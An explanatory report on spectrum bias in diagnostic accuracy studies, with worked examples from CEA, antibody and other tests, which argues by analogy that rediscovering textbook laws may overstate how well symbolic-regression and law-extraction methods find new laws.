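# Spectrum bias and what rediscovering known laws says about a law-finding method

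## What is spectrum bias, and what is a rediscovery test?

Spectrum bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test that arises when the mix of people in the study differs from the mix of people doctors will use the test on. Typically the study compares patients who are plainly ill with volunteers who are plainly well. Many tests can separate those two groups but still do badly on the patients in between, who are the ones doctors need a test for.

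A rediscovery test checks a computer method that looks for scientific laws in tables of data. Researchers give the method data that obey a textbook law and see whether it returns that law. When it does so for many laws, they often take the result as a reason to trust the method on data whose law nobody knows. But textbook laws may make these methods look more reliable than they are, as plainly ill patients do for a diagnostic test.

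### Two tests that disappointed

In 1978 the American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein published "Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many diagnostic tests had been introduced with optimism and then proved valueless. They identified two problems, either of which can occur without the other.

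One problem is too narrow a range of patients. A fair study needs diseased patients at every stage, from early and mild to advanced, and its non-diseased group must include people with similar illnesses. The other problem is a lack of independence between the test and the diagnosis. If the person who reads the test knows the diagnosis, or the person who makes the diagnosis has seen the test result, one judgement influences the other and the two agree more often than they should. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that the 1978 paper does not use the phrase "spectrum bias", although its discussion of the patient spectrum gave rise to it.

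Ransohoff and Feinstein took two tests as their examples. The better documented is the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, a substance that Phil Gold and Samuel Freedman in Montreal had found in 1965 in colon cancers and in the fetal gut, but not in the normal tissue next to the tumour. In *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System*, Thomson, Krupey and colleagues (1969) described a way to measure CEA in blood and claimed that it was highly specific. In early results, the test was positive in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and it found no antigen in healthy people or in patients whose disease lay outside the digestive system. Gold and Goldenberg later recalled in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* that these first data came from patients with established cancer, and that despite warnings the news spread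 that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand". Larger studies then found false negatives, particularly in early cancer, and false positives in people with other conditions.

One of those studies, *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972), came from the Cleveland Clinic. The researchers first tried the Montreal method unchanged and detected only 65% of cancers of the colon and rectum. With a better antiserum and a modified procedure, they detected 46 of 56, or 82%. But the same changes also produced more positives among patients without cancer. Of 18 people with transmural colitis or ileitis (deep inflammation of the bowel wall), 14 tested positive, as did 8 of 12 with diverticulitis. The amount of antigen did not help distinguish inflammation from cancer.

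The choice of patients probably doesn't explain all of this. The Cleveland team had technical trouble at the start, when only 60% of its samples were fit for study. It also counted anything above 1 nanogram per millilitre as positive, whereas the Montreal assay had a stated detection level of 2.5, and a lower threshold produces more positives. But one comparison in the paper does point to the patients. Another group, Moore and colleagues, had tested 41 people with colitis and found a single positive, who turned out at surgery to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues suggested that the results differed because their own colitis patients were extremely ill and needed operations, while most of Moore's were outpatients. The test gave opposite results in the two groups even though their recorded diagnosis was much the same.

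Ransohoff and Feinstein's second example was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test. White blood cells turn this pale yellow dye dark blue when they produce superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen they use to attack microbes. In 1968 Park and colleagues proposed using the colour change to tell bacterial infections from other illnesses, but the test proved disappointing for that purpose. Doctors still use it to diagnose chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white cells cannot make superoxide properly. Even then, the kind of patient matters, since according to *Diagnosis of Chronic Granulomatous Disease* the test is most sensitive for severe cases and can miss milder variants.

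### How to score a diagnostic test

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. For appendicitis, this can be a pathologist's examination of the appendix after surgery. The reference standard has to be independent of the test. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a UCSF textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, gives an example where it isn't. Doctors commonly diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of amylase or lipase. A study that uses this diagnosis to measure how well amylase detects pancreatitis is partly comparing amylase with itself. This is the second of the 1978 problems, and choosing patients better won't fix it.

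Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test calls positive. In the Cleveland study of the modified CEA test, 46 of 56 people with cancer of the colon or rectum tested positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test calls negative. In the same study, it was 86% among healthy people (12 of 14) but 22% among patients with transmural colitis or ileitis (4 of 18). Both specificities are calculated correctly, though the samples are small. A reader who saw only the first would overestimate how well the test performs among patients with bowel complaints.

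Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested the blood of 956 older residents of Busselton, Western Australia, for CEA. Forty-four tested positive, 15 of them heavy smokers. Over the next four years, six of the 44 died of cancers associated with CEA, and an examination of 21 others who seemed well found two more cancers. Eight of the 44 positives, or 18%, were therefore correct. Only 2% of the people with negative results developed such cancers, so the test carried some information, but the investigators concluded that it was not ready to be used alone for screening.

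Later estimates are more modest. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* gives a pooled sensitivity of 53% and specificity of 86% for CEA in diagnosing colorectal cancer, whereas the earlier result of 35 out of 36 implies a sensitivity of 97%. Even the pooled values may be too high, because the reviewers rated 40% of their 151 studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

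How a study recruits its patients strongly affects which of these numbers it reports. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2005) covers designs that sample people with and without the disease separately. A two-gate design, traditionally called a diagnostic case-control study, has one set of entry criteria for known cases and another for known non-cases. In a single-gate design, everyone enters by the same route, usually because a symptom suggests the disease, and the researchers find out afterwards who has it.

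Blood tests for endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb, illustrate the difference between single-gate and two-gate studies. In a single-gate study, women who come to a clinic with bleeding after the menopause all take the new test, and the reference standard then determines which of them have cancer. In a two-gate study, researchers collect blood from women who already have a diagnosis and, separately, from others such as healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Liquid Biomarkers for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Endometrial Cancer* counts 38 two-gate studies out of 56, and warns that healthy control groups probably make the markers look better than they are.

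Two-gate studies still have a proper use. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, felt they had to use the design in a study of hearing screening at school entry, because the condition is so rare that a single-gate study would find few cases. Rutjes and colleagues accept that an easy mix of patients can be an advantage early on, when the question is whether a test has any promise. A marker that fails on obvious cases is unlikely to succeed on doubtful ones. A two-gate study cannot directly give a predictive value, because the researchers decided how many cases and controls to recruit.

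Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One report describes a two-gate study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, in which the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. In the other report, which covers a cross-section of the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 92%. Suppose the doctor tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the infection.

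| | Two-gate study | Cross-sectional study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| Correct positives among 100 infected patients | 97 | 72 |
| False positives among 900 uninfected patients | 27 | 72 |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 50% |

If the doctor relies on the first report, a positive result looks like good grounds for antibiotics, but according to the second, the patient is about as likely to be infected as not. The doctor has already allowed for how common the infection is, so the difference comes entirely from the sensitivity and specificity that the studies measured. Orthopaedic patients rarely have anything that looks like a throat infection, and tests make most of their errors on borderline cases, not on people with unmistakable disease or none at all.

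Writers disagree about terminology. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because they see variation between groups of patients as inherent in testing. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep both terms and reserve "bias" for variation that changes how likely disease is after a given result. In this report, a spectrum effect is a real difference in a test's accuracy between kinds of patient, whether or not it misleads anyone. Spectrum bias is the error in a published accuracy figure when the mix of patients in the study differs from the mix who will take the test. For example, a pregnancy test may do better at an antenatal clinic, where most of the women are unmistakably pregnant, than in the wider community, where some are in the first weeks. That difference is a spectrum effect, and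 printing the clinic's figure on the box for home users would introduce spectrum bias.

### Recovering a law that is already in the textbook

In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the shape of a formula, and the method finds the numbers that make it fit the data best. Symbolic regression searches for the shape as well. It builds candidate formulas from simple pieces, such as plus, times, logarithm and sine, and looks for a short one that describes the data.

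The law of weight, F = mg, is a simple example. It gives the force of gravity on an object, F, as the object's mass m times the local strength of gravity g. Suppose a researcher prepares this table, with two rows from Earth, one from the Moon and one from Mars, and hands over the numbers without saying where they come from.

| m (kilograms) | g (newtons per kilogram) | F (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
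| 2.0 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 5.0 | 9.8 | 49.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5.0 | 3.7 | 18.5 |

The method tries formulas. It rejects F = m + g, which gives 11.8 for the first row, where the table has 19.6. It also rejects F = 9.8m, which matches both Earth rows exactly but gives 19.6 for the Moon, where the table has 3.2. F = m × g is short and matches every row, so the method returns it. The researcher compares this with the textbook and marks the problem as solved. The whole procedure, from choosing a known law to marking the result, is a rediscovery test. The share of problems on which a method returns the correct law is its recovery rate, which plays the same role as sensitivity in medicine. The choice of data affects how hard a problem is. If the researcher had supplied only the two Earth rows, F = 9.8m would have fitted perfectly, and nothing in the data could have shown that 9.8 was the value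 of a variable.

Law extraction is the attempt to turn what a trained neural network has learned into a formula or a rule. The researcher first trains the network to predict F from m and g. The network may become very good at this, but nobody can read its large set of numerical weights as a formula. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are designed to make extraction easier. They consist of adjustable curves, and after training a researcher can replace each curve with a symbolic expression that matches it. A rediscovery test works here too, since the researcher can train the network on data from a known law and see whether that law comes out.

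*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for symbolic regression from the University of Jena, argues for rediscovery tests by pointing out the weakness of the usual alternative, which is to check how well a formula predicts fresh data from the same range. Its example is Newton's law of cooling, by which a hot object's temperature falls towards that of the room and levels off. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes is accurate within those minutes, but afterwards it predicts that the object will be colder than the room. Testing formulas outside the original range would expose such failures, but suitable data are hard to get, and some rival formulas are nearly indistinguishable there. For large x, x² and x² + log x give almost the same values (at x = 100 they differ by about 0.05%), so a little noise hides a term that may matter to the science. It is cleaner to use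 data from a known law and check whether the method returns exactly that law.

The argument so far concerns how to score a method on problems with known answers. Kahlmeyer and colleagues go further and argue that a method that reliably rediscovers known laws "serves as a credible tool for discovering novel ones". Elsewhere they more cautiously call such methods good candidates for discovering new laws. They report that Miles Cranmer, who wrote the symbolic regression program PySR, similarly argued in 2023 that a method should count as useful for science if it can find real laws of the kind that scientists first worked out from noisy and imperfect data.

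This last inference has the same form as the one that failed for CEA. A method does well where the answer is already certain, and its users expect it to do about as well where the answer is in doubt. That expectation is sound only if the two sets of cases are similar enough. A patient with advanced cancer is an easy case because the disease is already obvious. A known law presented in a table like the one above may also be an easy case, because somebody who knew the law chose the two columns that matter, left out everything else and picked values that distinguish the rival formulas. Nobody can do this for a scientist who faces unexplained measurements.

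## How do clear-cut cases raise a test's measured accuracy?

Diabetes illustrates the mechanism well because doctors define it by a number, a fasting blood glucose of at least 7.0 millimoles per litre. A laboratory measures glucose with some error, so the reading may be a little higher or lower than the true level. Usher-Smith and colleagues call the true quantity X and the estimate Z. The test makes a mistake when X and Z fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

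Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 (about two thirds of readings are within 0.5 of the true level). If someone's true level is 7.1, the reading falls below 7.0 and the test misses the disease 42% of the time. At a true level of 7.5 this happens 16% of the time, and at 8.5 about 0.1% of the time. Below the cut-off, a healthy person at 6.9 has a 42% chance of a false positive, and one at 5.5 has almost none.

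A study that recruited only diabetics with a true level of 8.5 would therefore report a sensitivity of 99.9%, and one that recruited only diabetics at 7.1 would report 58%. The two studies would use the same laboratory and method, and would differ only in how far their patients are from the cut-off.

Besides random error, mistakes can arise because many markers respond to more than one disease. Doctors measure the hormone B-type natriuretic peptide (BNP) to help diagnose heart failure, but it can also be high in people with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. Patients who have one of these conditions but not heart failure are hard to distinguish by BNP from patients who do have heart failure. Including them lowers specificity, much as including mild cases lowers sensitivity.

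### One population or two

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated populations with different distributions of X. In the first simulation, X follows a single bell curve, and anyone above the cut-off has the disease. When 20% of the population has the disease, the test's sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 95%, so it misses 30 cases and gives 40 false positives per 1,000 people. In the second simulation, X has two humps with few people between them. At the same prevalence, sensitivity rises to 98% and specificity to 99%, so the test misses 4 cases and gives 8 false positives per 1,000 people. The researchers note that a study could end up with two humps by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community, which is a two-gate design.

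They also moved the single bell curve up and down while keeping the cut-off where it was. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, and each varied by about 30% over the range they simulated. This happens because moving the curve changes the share of each group that is close to the cut-off. When about 2% of people have the disease, the cut-off is far out in the upper tail, and 73% of those with the disease are within half a standard deviation of it. When half the population has the disease, only 38% of them are that close. Among people without the disease, under 5% are that close in the first population and 38% in the second.

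A two-gate study that compares very ill patients with very healthy volunteers exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity. If a hospital study recruits everyone doctors suspect of having the disease, and a health service then uses the test to screen the public, the study's figures will usually be too high for sensitivity and too low for specificity. A single-gate design doesn't prevent the second error, because the people who reach a hospital are already a selected group.

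Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, consider a hypothetical cheap tongue-swab test that detects tuberculosis only when a patient has at least a medium quantity of bacteria in the airways. Using estimates from accuracy studies and a population survey, they calculate that the test would detect 33% of all tuberculosis in the general population, 55% among people with tuberculosis who report a cough, and 68% among those who seek care for their symptoms. People with more bacteria tend to have worse symptoms, so each stage of selection removes some of the cases that the swab would miss. Kendall and colleagues therefore regard the quantity of bacteria a test needs as its real characteristic, and its sensitivity as a consequence of who takes it.

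Specificity also depends on who takes the test. Among people whose sputum cultures show no tuberculosis, the molecular test Xpert Ultra is positive more often in patients who seek care than in the general population. Kendall and colleagues suggest that past tuberculosis may explain this, since it can leave both lasting respiratory symptoms and traces of bacterial DNA.

### Sensitivity as a weighted average

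A study's sensitivity is an average over all the cases in it, and the average depends on the case mix. If researchers sort the cases into groups (strata) by severity, then

overall sensitivity = sum over strata of (share of cases in the stratum) × (sensitivity in the stratum).

A hypothetical test detects 98% of severe cases, 80% of moderate ones and 45% of mild ones. One study of the test recruits mostly patients with an established diagnosis, and a clinic later uses it on people with early symptoms.

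| Severity | Sensitivity | Share of cases in the study | Share of cases in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 98% | 80% | 15% |
| Moderate | 80% | 15% | 35% |
| Mild | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall sensitivity** | | **93%** | **65%** |

For the study, the sum is 0.80 × 98 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 45, or 92.65. For the clinic, it is 0.15 × 98 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.50 × 45, or 65.2. The test is as good at detecting a mild case in the clinic as it was in the study, but the proportion of mild cases is ten times higher in the clinic.

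Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, give an extreme version in which chance plays no part. Suppose that 80% of people with rheumatoid arthritis have an antibody called rheumatoid factor in their blood, and that a test detects it perfectly. The test's sensitivity for the disease is 80%, yet no patient has an 80% chance of a positive result, because patients with the antibody always test positive and those without it always test negative. In juvenile arthritis, the antibody is more common in children who fall ill at a later age, so the test's sensitivity would depend on the patients' ages. Barton and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a test's sensitivity for a disease without specifying the group of people.

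*Spectrum bias*, an article written from a general practitioner's point of view, notes that doctors usually need to know how a test performs in a particular subgroup, while studies tend to report weighted averages across broad populations. For a patient with mild symptoms, the relevant figure is 45%, so a doctor who relied on either average, 93% or 65%, would overestimate the test's accuracy.

The same formula gives specificity when the strata contain people without the disease. Suppose the test is negative for 99% of healthy volunteers, 90% of people with minor unrelated complaints and 60% of people with a condition that resembles the disease.

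| People without the disease | Specificity | Share in the study | Share in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers or visitors | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| Minor unrelated complaints | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| Look-alike conditions | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| **Overall specificity** | | **98%** | **73%** |

The two errors compound each other. If 200 of 1,000 clinic patients have the disease, the study's figures imply that about 92% of positive results will be correct. The clinic's own figures give 130 correct positives and 216 false ones, so 38% are correct.

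If a study reported its results by stratum, a clinic could recalculate the average with its own case mix, but only for strata that the study included. The study in the table above had no patients with look-alike conditions, so its data contain no information about the 60%, and a larger sample recruited in the same way wouldn't help.

### Other ways to lose the hard cases

Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe studies that compare the "sickest of the sick" with the "wellest of the well". They then use a study of BNP to calculate the effect of leaving out the look-alikes. The study recruited emergency patients who were short of breath, 842 of whom did not have acute heart failure. Of those 842, 72 (fewer than a tenth) had a long-standing weakness of the heart but were breathless for some other reason, such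 as bronchitis. Their average BNP was 346 picograms per millilitre, compared with 110 for the rest, and the cut-off was 100. Correctly including these patients gave a specificity of 76%, and leaving them out would have raised it to about 82%.

Hard cases can also disappear after recruitment, because researchers sometimes leave out patients whose test results are unclear. Kohn and colleagues compare three studies of ultrasound scans that emergency doctors performed at the bedside to find blood clots in the leg. Two, with 146 patients in total, found a sensitivity of 100% and a combined specificity of 95%. The third, with 183 patients, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. The first two recruited patients when it was convenient and may have excluded ambiguous scans. The third enrolled patients consecutively and required the doctor to call every scan positive or negative. Kohn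 and colleagues suggest that the exclusions might explain the difference, but they cannot confirm this. The explanation is plausible because a small or awkwardly placed clot is more likely to produce an unclear scan, and a doctor forced to decide is more likely to miss it.

But excluding ambiguous results does not always raise both sensitivity and specificity. If the doctors would have treated every unclear scan as positive, leaving those scans out lowers the measured sensitivity and raises the specificity. If they would have treated them all as negative, the reverse happens. Kohn and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results as a third category, so readers can see how often the test fails to give an answer.

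The reference standard can also remove hard cases. In the tuberculosis example, the tongue swab detects 68% of cases among people seeking care if laboratory culture is the reference standard. If the reference is instead Xpert, the molecular test on sputum, the swab's sensitivity in the same population is 80%. Xpert misses some patients who have few bacteria, and the swab misses them too. Because Xpert doesn't count these patients as having tuberculosis, missing them doesn't lower the swab's measured sensitivity.

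Deleting intermediate observations can raise a test's measured accuracy, as *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* showed by removing the 241 intermediate observations from a set of 856 population samples.

### How this differs from the effect of prevalence

A test's predictive value changes with prevalence even when the case mix stays the same, as its formula shows:

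positive predictive value = (P × Se) ÷ (P × Se + (1 − P) × (1 − Sp)),

where P is the prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Even if Se and Sp never change, a rarer disease means fewer true positives and more false ones.

Prevalence and case mix are easy to confuse. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, a review of blood tests for heart attacks, considers a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. In a group where 0.328% of people are having a heart attack, 1.54% of positive results are correct. Among patients with suspicious symptoms, 15.3% of whom are having one, 46% of positive results are correct. The whole difference comes from prevalence, because both calculations use the same sensitivity and specificity, though the review presents it as an illustration of spectrum bias. There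 would be spectrum bias if the 95% or the 80% were wrong for one of the groups.

The family doctor's two reports on a test for bacterial infection, by contrast, differed in case mix but not in prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues took the reports' accuracy figures from their own simulations, which gave 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity for the population with two humps, and 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity for the single bell curve. The difference is clearest in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a given result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. For a positive result, the ratio is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, in the two-gate study and 72 ÷ 8, or 9, in the cross-sectional one.

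A test's specificity would stay the same if a clinic doubled its number of patients without the disease but kept the same proportions of healthy people and look-alikes, but in practice prevalence and case mix often change together. Brenner and Gefeller (1997), in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*, modelled tests that apply a cut-off to an underlying trait. The distribution of the trait determines both how many people have the disease and how many are close enough to the cut-off for the test to misclassify them. They found that sensitivity and specificity typically vary strongly with prevalence, and likelihood ratios even more. Predictive values also vary a great deal, but usually less than they would if sensitivity and specificity were constant. This fits the single bell curve, where a rarer disease means more healthy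 people to test but a smaller proportion of them close to the cut-off.

The direction of the change isn't guaranteed, however. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) models markers that predict a future disease, without any scale of severity. Its example is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the model, a person develops the disease if they have certain necessary causes together with either the variant or an alternative cause. Sensitivity is the share of patients who carry the variant, and it depends only on how common the variant and the alternatives are.

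Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare two invented populations, with all the causes more common in the second. Prevalence rises from 10.9% in the first to 17.6% in the second, while sensitivity falls from 69.0% to 68.2% and specificity from 80.4% to 78.2%. The true positive predictive value in the second population is 40.0%. Someone who carried over the predictive value from the first would expect 30.0%, and someone who carried over its sensitivity and specificity and adjusted for prevalence would expect 42.9%. Adjusting for prevalence gives a closer estimate in this example, but it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which isn't quite true. The researchers argue that none of these measures is intrinsic to a marker, because they all depend on how the causes are distributed in the population.

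### When does a real difference become a bias?

If a test detects severe disease better than mild disease, a study that reports this is not mistaken. For this reason, Mulherin and Miller (2002) argued for the term "spectrum effect" in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*. They held that variation between subgroups is not a bias if researchers analyse it properly, for instance by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* repeats a related argument for the term, that an estimate from a narrow range of patients is valid for patients in that range.

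Elie and Coste keep both terms and distinguish them by whether the likelihood ratio changes. Sensitivity and specificity can vary without changing it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive likelihood ratio of 9, and so does a test with 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. A positive result is equally strong evidence in both cases, although a negative result is more reassuring in the first.

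They applied this distinction to the cervical smear test in 1,781 women, some attending routine screening and others referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Sensitivity was 70% at screening and 93% in the clinic, while specificity was 94% and 60%. The positive likelihood ratio was 12.3 at screening but only 2.3 in the clinic. About 5% of the screened women had disease, so a positive smear raised the probability to roughly 40%. The clinic's likelihood ratio would give about 12%. In this case, using the accuracy figure from the sicker population makes a positive screening result look less informative than it is.

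Part of the gap came from how the smears were read. The clinic figures are from routine readings by people who knew the woman's history. When two pathologists read the same smears without that information, and an independent expert settled any remaining disagreement, specificity in the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77% and sensitivity fell from 93% to 89%. After Elie and Coste adjusted for age and infection with human papillomavirus (the cause of cervical cancer), the setting no longer had a detectable effect on the likelihood ratios in these blinded readings. They attributed the setting's effect in the routine readings to the readers' knowledge of the patient, the lack of independence that Ransohoff and Feinstein had described alongside the narrow patient spectrum.

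Elie and Coste admit that "bias" may be a misleading word, because researchers normally use it for a flaw in a study's design. They keep it because a doctor who uses accuracy figures from the wrong group will misestimate a patient's probability of disease. Likewise, the 93% in the invented example is accurate for the patients in the study but becomes biased when someone quotes it for the clinic.

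## How large is the overstatement in medicine?

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to score the same tests twice on one set of blood samples, with and without the difficult samples. Sebastian Einhauser and colleagues did this for coronavirus antibody tests in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (2021).

### The same blood with and without the hard cases

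The team started from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county that the first wave of the pandemic hit hard. It had complete results from three antibody tests for 4,185 people. The team selected 430 of them who were positive on at least one test and 426 of similar age and sex who were negative on all three. It then weighted the results so that the 856 people represented the full 4,185.

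Their reference standard was a neutralisation test, which measures how far a blood sample can be diluted and still block half of the infections in a dish of cells. They counted a value of 20 or more as positive. Staff ran every test without knowing the results of the others.

For the second scoring, the researchers removed the 241 people whose neutralisation value was above 1 but below 100. That left 615 people with either plenty of neutralising antibodies or practically none. They fixed these limits beforehand and ran the analysis only once, so they didn't search for limits that would give a striking result. The reduced sample resembles those manufacturers used early in the pandemic. Roche, for example, validated one of its tests on 204 samples from 69 patients with a positive PCR result and on 5,272 samples from before December 2019.

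The table gives the sensitivity of four tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These intervals show how much uncertainty comes from the limited number of people.

| Test | All 856 people | 241 intermediate cases removed | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% (81–89) | 95.9% (92–98) | 97.3% |
| Regensburg laboratory's own test | 89.2% (86–92) | 98.2% (95–99) | 96% |
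| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% (91–96) | 100% (98–100) | 98.8% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% (95–98) | 99.5% (97–100) | 99.5% |

The YHLO test missed about 15% of people with neutralising antibodies in the population sample, but only 4% after the researchers removed the intermediate cases. The blood, the laboratories, the cut-offs and the reference standard stayed the same, so the change must come from the case mix. Specificity rose by less than 0.3 percentage points for each of the four tests, probably because most people in the county had never caught the virus and their blood was no harder to classify than blood from before the pandemic.

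The size of the change depends on how many people the researchers removed, and they removed a large share, 28%. The experiment shows that leaving out intermediate cases is enough to produce figures like the developers', but it can't prove that the developers got theirs this way. Einhauser and colleagues also note that the tests licensed earliest gained the most, and suggest that manufacturers had more varied samples later on. This is weak evidence because there were so few tests, and the newest, Roche's spike test, already detected 97% of cases in the population sample and had little room to improve.

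### Diagnostic odds ratios

It is hard to compare a rise from 85% to 96% with a rise from 97% to 99.5%, and harder still when specificity changes too. Researchers who survey many tests often use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition, divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

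diagnostic odds ratio = [Se ÷ (1 − Se)] ÷ [(1 − Sp) ÷ Sp].

If sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the odds of a positive result are 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.67, in people with the condition and 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176, in people without it. The ratio of the two odds is about 32. A test that gives positive results equally often in both groups has a ratio of 1.

Researchers measure the effect of a study design feature with the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with the feature divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. A value above 1 means that studies with the feature report higher accuracy. In the coronavirus study, removing the intermediate cases raised the YHLO test's diagnostic odds ratio from about 1,000 to about 4,800, a relative ratio of 4.7. The relative ratio for the Regensburg laboratory's test was about 8.

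The diagnostic odds ratio has drawbacks. Roche's nucleoprotein test had 100% sensitivity in the reduced sample, so its odds ratio there is infinite. The ratio can also stay almost unchanged when a change in case mix raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A test with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity has the same ratio, 13.5, as one with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, although doctors would use the two very differently.

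### Two surveys of published studies

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. They took the studies from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of one test, and used regression to compare studies with and without particular shortcomings. Only 15 of the 218 evaluations met all eight of their criteria for good design and reporting.

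Lijmer and colleagues found the largest effect in studies that recruited patients with the disease and a separate control group, which had a diagnostic odds ratio 3.0 times as high as studies of a clinical population (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). The diagnostic odds ratio was 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) when researchers used one reference test for people with positive results and another for people with negative results, and 1.3 times as high (1.0 to 1.9) when the person interpreting the reference test knew the result of the test under study. Of the two problems that Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978, the choice of patients seems to have had a larger effect than knowledge of the other result, at least in this collection of studies. Studies that did not describe the people they tested also reported higher accuracy, with a diagnostic odds ratio 1.4 times as high.

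Anne Rutjes and her colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006). They used 31 meta-analyses containing 487 studies in total, none of them from the meta-analyses in the 1999 survey. They estimated the effects of the design features together, so each estimate adjusts for the other features. The tests' diagnostic odds ratios ranged from 1.2 to 565, with a median of 30.

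The table compares the main results of both surveys. To give a sense of scale, the last column is a calculation of what a study with each feature would report for a test with a true diagnostic odds ratio of 30 (sensitivity and specificity both about 85%). It assumes that the error affects sensitivity and specificity equally.

| Feature of the study | Survey | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Reported accuracy of an 85% test |
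|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease and a separate control group | Lijmer and colleagues | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 90% (89–92) |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 survey | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 92% (81–97) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 survey | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 87% (85–89) |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 survey | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 87% (85–89) |
| Patients selected because a doctor had referred them for the test | 2006 survey | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 79% (75–84) |

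The estimate of 4.9 for severe cases and healthy controls is the highest in the table and the least certain. It comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses. Its interval includes 1, so these data are compatible with both no effect and an effect far larger than the one Lijmer and colleagues found.

The two meta-analyses also gave different results. One covered a test for infection with gram-negative bacteria that uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood, and the design severely exaggerated that test's accuracy. The effect was much smaller in the other, which covered the CAGE questionnaire, four questions that doctors use to detect alcohol abuse or dependence. An average of two such different results is little help in predicting the effect for a third test.

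Lijmer and colleagues' interval is narrower partly because their statistical model assumed that a design flaw has the same effect on every test. The 2006 survey let the effect vary from one meta-analysis to another, and its authors attribute their wider intervals to this. A threefold increase is therefore a reasonable average for the 1999 studies, but dividing a particular test's diagnostic odds ratio by three would not reliably give its real accuracy. The two reports on Usher-Smith and colleagues' hypothetical test for bacterial infection imply a relative ratio of about 35, close to the upper limit of the interval for severe cases and healthy controls.

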